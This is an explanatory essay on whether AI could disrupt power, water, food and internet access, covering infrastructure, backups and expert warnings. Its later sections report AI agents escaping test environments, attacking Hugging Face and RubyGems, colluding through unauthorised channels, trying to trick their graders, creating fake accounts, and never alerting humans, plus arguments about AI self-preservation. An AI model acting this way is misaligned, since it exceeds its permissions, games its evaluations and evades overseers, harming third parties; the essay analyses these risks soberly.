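# Could AI disrupt food, water, electricity and internet access?

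## How the four services work, and what it would take for AI to disrupt them

Could AI cut off electricity, drinking water, food or internet access, and if so, for how many people and for how long? In 2026, AI executives, former defence officials, security researchers and investors, including Andreas Stuhlmüller, co-founder of the AI company Elicit, warned that AI could help to do this, and some said it could happen within a year. Other specialists expect accidents rather than attacks, or attacks that do real damage in one place but end quickly.

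The four services fail in different ways and at different speeds. A power grid can collapse in minutes or less. Taps take longer to run dry because storage tanks have to empty first, and shops take longer still to run out of food. Internet access can fail in one town while working normally in the next.

### Electricity

A grid connects power stations to homes and businesses through high-voltage transmission lines, substations that lower the voltage, and local distribution wires. It stores very little energy compared with what it carries, so generation has to match consumption continuously. National Grid ESO, which operated Britain's grid until 2024, described this matching as "second by second".

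Operators track the balance between generation and consumption through frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second. The standard is 50 hertz in Britain and 60 in North America. Britain's grid tolerates only a very small deviation, according to *What is frequency?*, an explainer from NESO, its current operator. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators briefly make up the difference from their own momentum, which slows them and lowers the frequency. The frequency falls faster when the shortfall is larger or when there is less spinning mass on the system. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which enlarges the shortfall.

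Several layers of control are meant to prevent that. The U.S. Department of Energy groups them as frequency response, balancing and voltage control. Some are automatic, and control-room staff operate others. A last resort is load shedding, or cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. In the San Diego blackout of September 2011, the U.S. Energy Information Administration reported, frequency across the western grid stayed below 60 hertz for about 25 seconds before the system automatically shed load. Load shedding is automated because that is too little time for a person to diagnose much.

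When these defences fail, the grid can suffer a cascading blackout, in which each line or generator that disconnects overloads or destabilises others. Engineers may then have to attempt a black start, which means restarting the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity. The continental United States has over 7,000 power plants on three independent grids, according to Andrew Faulhaber's article *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The collapse of one grid would therefore not by itself black out the whole country.

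### Water, food and internet access

A water utility draws water from a river, reservoir or well, filters and disinfects it, and pumps it into mains and raised tanks. Water flows from the tanks by gravity, so a full tank keeps up the pressure for a while after the pumps stop. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Power Resilience Guide for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2023) estimates that pumping uses between 55 and 90 per cent of a drinking water utility's electricity.

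If the pumps stay off after the tanks have run down, the pipes lose pressure. That pressure keeps out soil and groundwater, so contaminants can enter without it, and the utility may have to tell people to boil their water even after the flow returns. Low pressure also makes it harder to fight fires. If sewage pumps stop, untreated waste can flow into rivers or back up into houses. Local governments own most public water utilities in the United States, and one town's pipes are usually separate from the next town's, which matters when assessing whether AI could disrupt water across a whole country.

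Food passes from farms through factories, warehouses, wholesalers and shops, often across borders, rather than through a single network. In Britain, home production came to about 60 per cent of the value of the food consumed in 2025, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Chilled and frozen goods have to stay cold the whole way (the "cold chain"). Deliveries have to keep coming because shops hold only days' worth of fresh stock. Most customers pay by card or phone, so a shop full of food may be unable to sell it if those payments fail.

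Britain's National Audit Office thinks the pursuit of efficiency has kept costs down but left the food supply chain more exposed to shocks. Even so, businesses switched suppliers and kept food available overall during the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyberattacks on retailers such as Marks and Spencer and Co-op, mostly with little help from government. No recent event has tested how the system would cope with an outright failure of supply. The food ministry had judged that no individual site was critical enough to list in the national database of critical infrastructure. The audit office reasonably treats this as a gap in planning, though the ministry's judgement also gives some idea of how dispersed the system is.

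Internet access depends on several things that can fail separately. A home or phone connects to an access provider, whose network joins others through exchanges and long-distance cables, many of them under the sea. Through routing, networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so that data can be sent along a suitable path. Name lookup, handled by the Domain Name System, turns a website's name into a numeric address. Many sites and apps run on computers rented from a handful of cloud providers. A cut cable can isolate an island or only slow a continent's traffic, depending on what other paths exist. A fault at a cloud provider takes down services even for people whose own connection works.

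That last kind has recently been the most visible. *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), a survey by the insurer Allianz, cites two failures that were not attacks. An error at Amazon's cloud business AWS in October 2025 affected over 1,000 companies and millions of users, and a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike hit millions of Windows systems in 2024. Allianz's head of risk consulting, Michael Bruch, calls the reliance on so few providers a new kind of "monopoly risk". The network company Cloudflare counted more than 180 internet disruptions worldwide in 2025, some lasting several days. The causes included power outages, damaged subsea cables and technical glitches.

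### The computers behind the equipment

Computers control pumps, breakers, valves and refrigeration plant. Engineers call the computers and devices that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit of these systems. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a breaker) changes the process to bring the measurement back to the target. For example, when a sensor in a water tank detects that the level has fallen below the target, the controller might start a pump, then stop it once the level is restored.

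The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens valves, runs pumps or switches equipment according to stored instructions. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, as with water mains or a transmission grid, a control centre collects readings from the field sites every few seconds or every minute, shows them to an operator on a screen, and sends out new targets. Many field devices are programmed to keep working without the control centre, so losing it is serious but does not necessarily stop the service.

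Restarting an office computer takes ten minutes, but restarting a controller in the middle of a process may halt production or create a hazard, so operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. OT hardware lasts ten to fifteen years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office hardware, and some OT runs operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. Both the vendor and the operator have to test any fix thoroughly before anyone installs it. Older devices may lack encryption, error logs or even password protection. Control engineers worry first about people getting hurt, while office security teams worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of data.

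These differences both help and hinder an attacker. Slow patching leaves known flaws open for a long time, and OT is much less isolated than it used to be because companies have connected it to office networks and remote access. But to produce a chosen physical result, an intruder who breaks into a controller must also understand the process it runs, and separate safety systems may shut that process down first. Staff may also be able to switch to manual control. NIST advises operators to design systems that can step down from full automation to partial automation and then to none. However, a given utility may no longer have enough trained people on shift to work that way.

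Some disruptions don't involve operational technology (OT). In 2025, attackers targeted British retailers' business systems, and the effects still reached the shops.

### What goes when the power goes

NIST describes electric power as one of the most commonly identified sources of disruption across connected infrastructures. Telecommunications, finance, healthcare, transport, water pumps and cold stores all depend on it. Grids, in turn, depend on communications for control. In one NIST example, a control centre loses its communications link, which leads to a large generator going offline, a wide-area blackout, and then problems at refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

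Texas went through something similar in the winter storm of February 2021, without any attacker. RetailWire's *Do grocers need to get better at planning for weather-related disasters?*, a trade-press report from the time, describes H-E-B, a large regional grocer, closing some shops and shortening hours because they lacked both power and water, while food spoiled in people's refrigerators. By Friday night the electricity was back, but the water systems were still crippled.

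How long a service outlasts the grid depends on its backups. EPA's guide has the most useful set of figures:

| Backup | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone towers on batteries or other backup power | About 24 to 48 hours |
| Poorly maintained generators during Hurricane Sandy (2012) | Many failed after 24 to 48 hours |
| One utility's fuel store, enough for five days at 70 per cent load | Seven to nine days in practice |
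| A typical standby generator | A rating of at most 200 hours a year, or just over eight days without a break |
| A generator's interval between services | 240 hours, or ten days of continuous running |

A water utility can run on backup power for about a week if it plans well, but only for a day or two if it plans badly. Some utilities have no backup power. According to EPA (2024), neither of the two main US federal water laws requires it, and not all states do.

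Fuel is the weak point in longer outages. By a US Army Corps of Engineers rule of thumb, a diesel generator burns 0.07 gallons an hour per kilowatt of capacity, or 840 gallons a day for a 500-kilowatt generator. Someone has to deliver that fuel, but the outage may also have shut the supplier or blocked the roads. Operators can make their fuel last longer. During Hurricane Sandy, the water utility in New Brunswick, New Jersey, switched off its membrane filters, which use a lot of power, and ran the whole plant on gravity filters. It cut its daily fuel use from 120,000 gallons to 40,000 and stayed in operation for six more days. Electricity companies can help by restoring power to water plants early. Dominion Energy in Virginia flags water plants in its system so that it knows at once when one loses power.

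Disasters seem to disrupt food supplies more by breaking the supply chain than by cutting off electricity. *Preparing for the 2026 hurricane season* (Badour, 2026), advice from an American food retailers' association to its members, warns that outages put refrigerated and frozen goods at risk and that storms disrupt deliveries. In a survey of shops after Hurricane Harvey, summarised by the American Planning Association, each day without electricity added only 0.4 days of closure and 1.2 days of shorter hours, while supply chain disruption meant nearly eight more days without fresh dairy or bread. CNA, an American research organisation, similarly concluded in 2017 that for the first two to four weeks after a catastrophe in a large city, the main obstacle is transporting the food that already exists, not a shortage of it.

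Harvey, however, struck only one region, and the rest of the country could send lorries, fuel and repair crews. It is therefore weak evidence about a nationwide blackout. The British government's risk register lists a national power outage among the unlikely events that could make the food supply chain fail, and a national exercise in 2023 found that many response plans across government would not be sufficient for such an outage.

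### Three sizes of disruption

These backup times suggest where to draw the lines between a nuisance, an emergency and a catastrophe. A local disruption lasting hours affects a town, a city or one company's service area, and ends before most batteries, tanks and generators run out. People are cold or cut off, and some who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger, but nearby shops and hospitals still function.

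A regional disruption lasting days affects roughly a state or a group of provinces. Phone towers stop working on the second day, poorly maintained generators fail, chilled food spoils, and water supply is disrupted wherever the utility had no backup. Help still arrives from outside the region. Texas in 2021 is an example.

A national disruption lasting weeks affects most of a country and outlasts nearly everything in the table above. The only unaffected places that could send repair crews, spare parts and fuel are abroad. EPA similarly distinguishes outages of two or three days from those of several weeks.

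Real events do not always fit this scale. The AWS failure of October 2025 extended beyond any single region but was brief, while a small town can lose its water for two weeks. Such cases can be compared using person-hours of outage, which is the number of people without a service multiplied by the hours they lack it. If 1,000 people lose power for six hours, that is 6,000 person-hours.

The same calculation shows roughly how far past attacks fall short of the gravest warnings. In December 2015 attackers cut the power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian homes for six hours, the first known outage from a cyberattack. If, as a round figure, 500,000 people lived in those homes, the attack caused 3 million person-hours of outage. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, estimates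 that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. A week has 168 hours, so that is 16.8 billion person-hours, more than 5,000 times the rough figure for Ukraine. Van der Merwe himself puts the gap between his scenario and the worst grid cyberattack on record at four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times. His scenario would affect nearly a third of the American population, which puts it somewhere between the regional and the national size.

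Outages with the same total person-hours can do very different amounts of harm, so the total has to be read alongside the duration. An hour without power for 100 million people and a week without it for 600,000 come to almost the same number of person-hours. Most people would soon forget the hour, but the week would outlast batteries, fuel and frozen food, and people might die.

### What a catastrophe would require

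AI can play a part in a disruption of the largest size only if several conditions all hold in the same event.

1. There is a capable attacker, or else a system faulty enough to do the damage unaided. The attacker may be a state, a criminal group, a lone person with AI assistance, or an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line.
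2. The attacker has a motive to cause an outage and not merely to steal or extort. In an accident, an error takes the place of the motive.
3. The attacker or the faulty system has access to computers on which the service depends.
4. The access leads to a physical effect: the pump stops, the breaker opens, the lorry does not leave the depot. For internet access the equivalent is that traffic no longer arrives.
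5. The effect spreads to many places, either because they share a component or because one failure brings down the next.
6. It lasts longer than repair takes in ordinary outages, and longer than the backups.
7. Large numbers of people die, or the economic damage is very large.

Attackers have met the first four of these conditions together, as the Ukrainian case shows, but doing so is hard. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, an intruder in critical infrastructure has to get in, develop the attack, put it in place, escape detection and carry it out. The intruder also has to overcome layers of defence and understand the physical process. BlueDot argues in its course material that AI makes several of these steps easier. That doesn't affect the last three conditions, which depend as much on how engineers built the grid and how much diesel the waterworks stores as on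 what the attacker knows.

Accidents avoid some of the difficulty of an attack, because a faulty AI system may already have the access that an intruder would have to gain. It therefore matters how much authority operators give AI, which on the grid is modest so far. In International Energy Agency surveys cited in CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, 23 per cent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, and operators preferred to keep software in an advisory role for critical decisions. CSIS still warns that faulty or badly trained models could make reliability worse.

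The need for seven conditions to hold is only partly reassuring. If each had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of all seven holding would be less than 1 per cent; at 80 per cent each, it would be about 21 per cent. Modest disagreements about individual conditions therefore become large disagreements about the outcome. The calculation can also understate the risk, because it covers one attempt when there may be many, and because a single change, such as a much more capable AI model, could make several conditions more likely at once. Van der Merwe looked at two routes to his $100 billion blackout, physical damage to critical equipment and a cascading blackout that the attacker both triggers and sustains, and found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. There may be no single step that defenders could block to rule out such an attack.

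People disagree about which condition is hardest to meet. Those who expect wide outages soon tend to think that skill was the main obstacle and that AI is removing it. Others worry more about AI systems acting without a human attacker, in which case human motives wouldn't matter. Those who consider accidents a bigger risk than attacks point out that an error needs no motive and often comes from someone or something that already has access. Those who expect serious but local and brief damage concede much about skill and access, but doubt that the effect would spread far enough or last long enough to overwhelm repair crews.

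## The case that attackers using AI could cause wide outages soon

Those who expect wide outages soon think utilities cannot protect their old equipment before AI gives many more attackers the skill to disrupt it.

In October 2026 Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit called it plausible that within a year AI-powered attacks could target the power grid, the financial system, internet infrastructure or water supplies. He advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Amanda Caswell, who reported the warning in *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* (Tom's Guide), noted that he gave no evidence for the timeline. "Plausible" is also weaker than "likely", since people can call something plausible when they give it only a one-in-ten chance.

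His warning followed an attack on French supermarkets on the night of 11 October. Hackers took control of refrigeration in hundreds of shops and heated some units to up to 50°C, which spoiled food, damaged equipment and reportedly started fires. Nobody has confirmed that they used AI. The attack supports only part of Stuhlmüller's case, that poorly protected equipment can fail in hundreds of places on one night. People may be able to cause such failures without AI.

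### Other warnings

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 100 companies signed at first, and TechInformed later counted over 150 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several major banks. The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and they listed hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet among the things at risk. They did not predict that water or power would fail, and they thought defenders could use AI to make computer systems much safer if they acted at once.

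In February, Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, had warned of a far worse attack. He told *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter from the news site Axios, that AI might make possible "the equivalent of several nuclear bombs being used to totally paralyze another country". He worried that intruders would use AI to get deep into a utility's systems faster, cut the power, and then disable the backups so that the utility could not recover in time.

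That would make EPA's figures on how long water plants and phone towers can run without the grid much less reassuring. But Panetta contrasted the backups with "that targeted computer", so he may have meant standby computer systems rather than diesel generators. A remote attacker cannot reach a generator that has no network connection. Losing the standby computers could still slow a black start.

Others in the same set of interviews were almost as worried that an attack would come, but less worried about its size. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, thought an attack of unprecedented scale was "assured", in perhaps one year or five. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, could imagine a power outage in "a major city or even a bunch of cities in the Midwest". He expected the attackers to choose a few targets or one industry, because using up their best tools on everything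 would make no sense.

Axios interviewed more than 50 leaders from government, AI, business and security for VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027: The reckoning* (2026), published on 22 November. According to ot.gr, a Greek business site that summarised the interviews, both enthusiasts and harsh critics of AI expected constant, increasingly sophisticated and very disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. They thought people would learn to live with outages as they do with the weather. In their good scenario, people lose access to their bank, or flights stop, for a day. Most of the AI and government leaders expected at least small attacks and feared much larger ones. The hedge fund Bridgewater was already managing money on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of an attack destabilising the economy within a year.

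AI companies have voiced some of these fears in private. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was telling senior officials that its unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. In October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the public backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet "or even power and water". That report, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), also said that many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. The insiders' predicted timing deserves little weight as evidence because they are anonymous and Axios did not give their reasons,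 though they may know more than outsiders about what the next models can do.

Many of those giving warnings would gain from a rush to buy security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which signed the August letter, sell them, and the AI developers who signed want defenders to use their models. The signatories asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to widen access to capable models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines of their own.

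The signers could still be right. Some have reasons not to exaggerate the threat, since the banks would be buying security and an AI company that admits its products could help attackers invites regulation. Corey Thuen, who founded the security firm Gravwell and so also has a commercial interest, told IT Brew for *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that much of the talk of AI "going rogue" was marketing, but he agreed that the predictions of supercharged attacks had come true. A better check is to compare the argument with the findings of government agencies and incident investigators.

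### The argument from cheap expertise

The argument has five premises, some of which rest on observation more than others.

1. Much of the equipment behind essential services is old and poorly protected. (Observed, most clearly at small sites.)
2. Its main protection was that few people had the expertise to attack it. (An inference from the past, better for criminals than for states.)
3. AI makes that expertise cheap. (Observed for some steps of an attack, predicted for the rest.)
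4. Open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run or alter them outside the developer's control, spread the expertise. (Observed for weaker models, predicted for the strongest.)
5. Defenders are too slow to fix the equipment first. (Observed so far, predicted to continue.)

The conclusion, that attackers will soon cause wide outages, is a prediction.

The French refrigeration systems used outdated technology, no longer received updates, and were connected directly to the internet with their default passwords, according to *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită pentru atacuri asupra infrastructurii esențiale*, a Romanian report on a warning by Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that hackers attacked more than 100 US water facilities in July, 30 of them in Minnesota.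 However, weak security in supermarket refrigeration is poor evidence that the control room of a transmission grid would be easy to attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US military's Cyber Command, put water and food among the less protected sectors.

**Scarce expertise.** Water and power equipment has long had weaknesses, but hackers used to need a lot of time to learn how each system worked. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applied this argument to American water systems in an analysis that the Center for AI Safety summarised. These systems consist of so many separate facilities, each serving a small area, that breaking into them one at a time was hardly worth the work. If AI automates much of the searching and breaking in, an attacker can work on many facilities at once. I think this is the strongest step in the case, because it requires AI only to be cheaper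 than a human expert, not better.

The scarcity of expertise explains less about the behavior of states that already have experts. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have got into American critical infrastructure without causing outages. Nakasone thinks states hold back because they know the United States would respond, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace", as he said in Axios' *The Big One*. Easier access to expertise matters more for criminals, activists and weaker states. Some capable states do attack, though. Britain and other European countries accused Russia of an attempted attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 that could have left about 500,000 people without power.

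On 19 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against components common in water, energy and chemical plants. Chinese state-sponsored groups that use AI can now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Center for AI Safety. The centre also described a hack that shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Investigators suspect Iranian hackers, possibly with AI's help. If AI did help, this is the closest case yet to what the warnings describe, though it involved only one plant.

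Other cases show how much attackers still have to do themselves. In January, intruders at a Mexican water utility used Anthropic's Claude to find its monitoring screens but failed to get into the operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The security company Orange Cyberdefense had found no fully automated AI attacks among the incidents it analysed, its head of research said, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. AI clearly helps attackers search, write code and attack more often, but it is much less certain whether it can also supply the engineering knowledge needed to produce a chosen physical effect.

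**Open-weight models.** "You can't control who is going to have access to this," Panetta said of AI attack tools. Taiwanese researchers found that the Chinese groups mostly used DeepSeek, which is less capable than the leading American models but cheaper and less likely to refuse requests. Some also used Claude Code and ChatGPT, so keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't stop every attacker from using it. Inc. Russia reported that the FBI warned in November of a free program that lets attackers automate their work with AI agents.

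The strongest models have not yet spread in this way. In simulated tests by the security company Frenos, described by Yeni Şafak, the top commercial models produced workable attack plans about 90 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the best open-weight model. How soon attackers could cause wide outages therefore depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. States may not have to wait. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to run Meta's tests of AI hacking ability, discussed how states could train open-weight models further and turn them into weapons.

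**Slow defenders.** An attacker can scan thousands of sites for the same flaw, while engineers have to fix one device at a time. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy describes the problem as "minutes to exploit, months to recover" in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*. This exaggerates the gap a little, because it compares the time needed to exploit one flaw with the time needed to discover and recover from a whole incident. But Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, also sees water and electricity companies struggling to install fixes in time. He suggested that stability might not return for about a year and a half, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*.

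Saxe thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to remove flaws in bulk and to watch their networks. He and Clinton could both be right. A large software company can fix its own code in days, but industrial equipment is slow to patch, which still holds back small waterworks. The US government's effort to protect water systems, Project Watershed 250, began as a six-month pilot in Texas and will expand nationally only if the pilot succeeds.

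### From more attacks to wide outages

Together, the premises make a good case that attacks on essential services will become more common and that less skilled people will carry them out. Horne similarly warned that by 2028 attackers could use AI to exploit years-old weaknesses in many more places at once.

The people Axios interviewed thought that blacking out a whole region would probably take a national government. They also thought that even a successful attack on the American grid would probably stay regional, because thousands of separate companies run it and no single switch controls it. Faulhaber's article for CSIS opens with a scenario in which power, phones, banking and purchases of food and fuel all fail together. The scenario is set in 2030, well after the dates in most of the warnings.

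Attackers might instead cause many small outages that add up to a wide one. Stopping the water for three days at 100 utilities, each serving 10,000 people, would come to 72 million person-hours, about 24 times the rough figure for Ukraine in 2015. Matching the total in van der Merwe's $100 billion blackout would take more than 23,000 such utilities. The outages could last longer, however, if all the utilities needed the same few specialists to restore their controllers.

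## The case that AI systems could disrupt services on their own

In the attacks described so far, people chose the targets. Some AI researchers and executives also fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Such a system could cut off electricity or water without a human attacker.

An AI system might disrupt a service because disruption is its goal, because an outage helps it achieve another goal, or as a side effect of unrelated work. "Goal" here means only the result that the system's behaviour steers towards. Software that switches off a pump stops the water whether or not it experiences anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by the Center for AI Safety, objects to emotional descriptions of AI agents because AIs "do not experience anything", and he may be right.

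### Amodei's warning about the internet

The best-known warning is about the internet. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked AI companies to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*" (a tendency to do things its developers did not intend) might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large number of compromised computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

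Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could do by some point between March and September 2027. He gave no probability that it would happen, and he did not mention electricity, water or food in that passage. *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Business Standard, said a takeover could mean attacks on electrical grids, water systems, transport and financial institutions.

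Taking over computers also wouldn't necessarily cut people off. A botnet's controller reaches the compromised machines through the internet, and so needs most connections to keep working. People might still lose access if the swarm overloaded some networks, or if engineers disconnected networks to get rid of the swarm. Theft, lost data and the cost of cleaning infected machines could make up much of Amodei's damage figure without a long outage, even though that figure is at least double the $100 billion that van der Merwe associates with a week-long blackout for 100 million people.

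Several security specialists thought the prediction went too far. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it uses so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that a swarm of AI agents would cost more to run than an ordinary botnet, because it needs models and a great deal of computing power. A company whose commercial model was being used could cut the swarm off, and even with an open-weight model, somebody would have to pay for the computers. Lee called this dependence on models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", though it would be a weaker constraint if the swarm could steal its computing power.

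A swarm could do a lot of harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The accidental failures at AWS and CrowdStrike support his point by showing how far trouble at one provider can spread. Amodei's warning is more convincing when applied to shared providers than to the entire internet.

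The critic Dave Karpf raised the question of Amodei's interests in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. Slowing everyone down could benefit the company in the lead. But Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself. Endorsing the slowdown doesn't commit him to the forecast about the internet.

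### What developers' own agents did in 2026

The July attack is Amodei's main evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

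According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the investigations, the agents were looking for information about the automated system that graded their tests so that they could trick it. They divided the attack into eight lines of work. Some agents acknowledged in their messages that the human evaluators had not intended an attack on Hugging Face. Some of those agents did not take part, and others joined after other agents urged them to, but none alerted a human.

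Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of servers, but OpenAI said they had not affected customer data or the availability of services. Amodei himself called the economic damage minimal. OpenAI later restricted access to the parameters of the model responsible. It had lost control of the agents for some days, which is much less serious than being unable to stop them at all.

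More cases soon emerged. OpenAI agents had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers, where they traded test answers, and researchers found at least ten other websites that agents had used to communicate without permission. Franzen also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used repository of software packages, in May. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. The RubyGems case is the most relevant of these to a wide outage, because a single bad package can reach every organisation that installs it.

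Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own tests and announced on 30 July that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had treated those systems as part of the exercise, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*.

During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an AI agent tried to upload malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A student in Texas caught the attempt and thought the agent was a person. Fox LA's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could take over the internet within a year* mentions the institute's finding that an Anthropic agent created fake accounts to trick real people in a security test. This may be the same incident.

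None of these accounts describes a loss of electricity, water, food or internet access. In November, disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator led to speculation that AI had caused such a loss. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced several of the disruptions to ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. IBTimes UK reported that neither officials nor the companies had found evidence of malicious AI.

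Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, rejects the idea that OpenAI's agents went rogue. He told the Associated Press that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. He called the security of the test environments "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, described the Hugging Face attack as negligence.

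There is a good case that the July attack does not prove AI systems have developed independent aims, but that case is less reassuring about outages. If flawed training and poor security were enough to make 700 agents attack an uninvolved company, it could happen again at any developer that makes the same mistakes, and the next target might be a utility.

Amodei accepts part of their diagnosis. He attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He and Misra seem to disagree mostly about how easy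 the problem is to fix. Developers can tighten security fairly quickly, but it is harder for them to be sure that training has removed the unwanted behaviour because, as Amodei admits, they still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

### Disruption as a goal

To deliberately deprive people of power or water, an AI system would need to maintain a hostile aim and hide it from its developer. It would also need to get into many utilities, understand their equipment and keep undoing repairs. None of the 2026 incidents came close to this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to improve their test results.

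Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told the New York Post that AI systems could attack the electricity grid, transport systems and financial markets, according to 24sata's *Scenarij sudnjeg dana* (2026). In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he suggested a motive, saying that AI systems have a strong instinct for self-preservation and might come to see humans as a threat. But the attacks he imagined there included blocking sunlight from the Earth and removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Those would take machines far more powerful than today's, so this scenario is weak evidence about the risk to the grid in 2027.

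Russell's other example, from a conversation with Gilman in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, is a cyberattack that leaves a whole country without electricity, or without working banks and payments, for several weeks. He was illustrating the size of a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster. Human attackers using AI could carry out such an attack just as well as an AI acting alone.

One objection is that AI systems depend on the infrastructure they would be disrupting. Models run in data centres, which need electricity, network connections and people to maintain them. An AI system that had the goal of continuing to operate would have a reason to keep all of that working. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the most capable models need "massive data centers just to run them", and that very few places in the world could host them. He was arguing that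 such models could not easily copy themselves elsewhere, but the same dependence means that a nationwide blackout would threaten their own operation.

The objection is strongest against an AI that aims for a long national blackout and has other goals it must keep running to pursue. It is weaker if the outage is in another country, or is short enough for a data centre to get through on its own generators. It is weaker still for water and food. A town's taps could run dry without affecting a data centre 500 miles away, though a national food shortage would eventually affect the people who maintain the machines.

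The objection also assumes that AI systems reliably protect themselves, as Russell believes, but the evidence from July is mixed. Some agents risked failing and being shut down by running the grading system on themselves, because the results would help the other agents trick it. Those agents did not put their own survival first, although they may have been protecting the group.

### Disruption as a means to another goal

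An AI system could cause an outage on purpose without being hostile to people, if the outage would help it reach some other goal, such as avoiding shutdown or obtaining money. This is closer to what happened in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to hold useful information. They would probably have attacked an electricity company if they had expected to find the same information there, but breaking in to read files would not have cut anyone's power.

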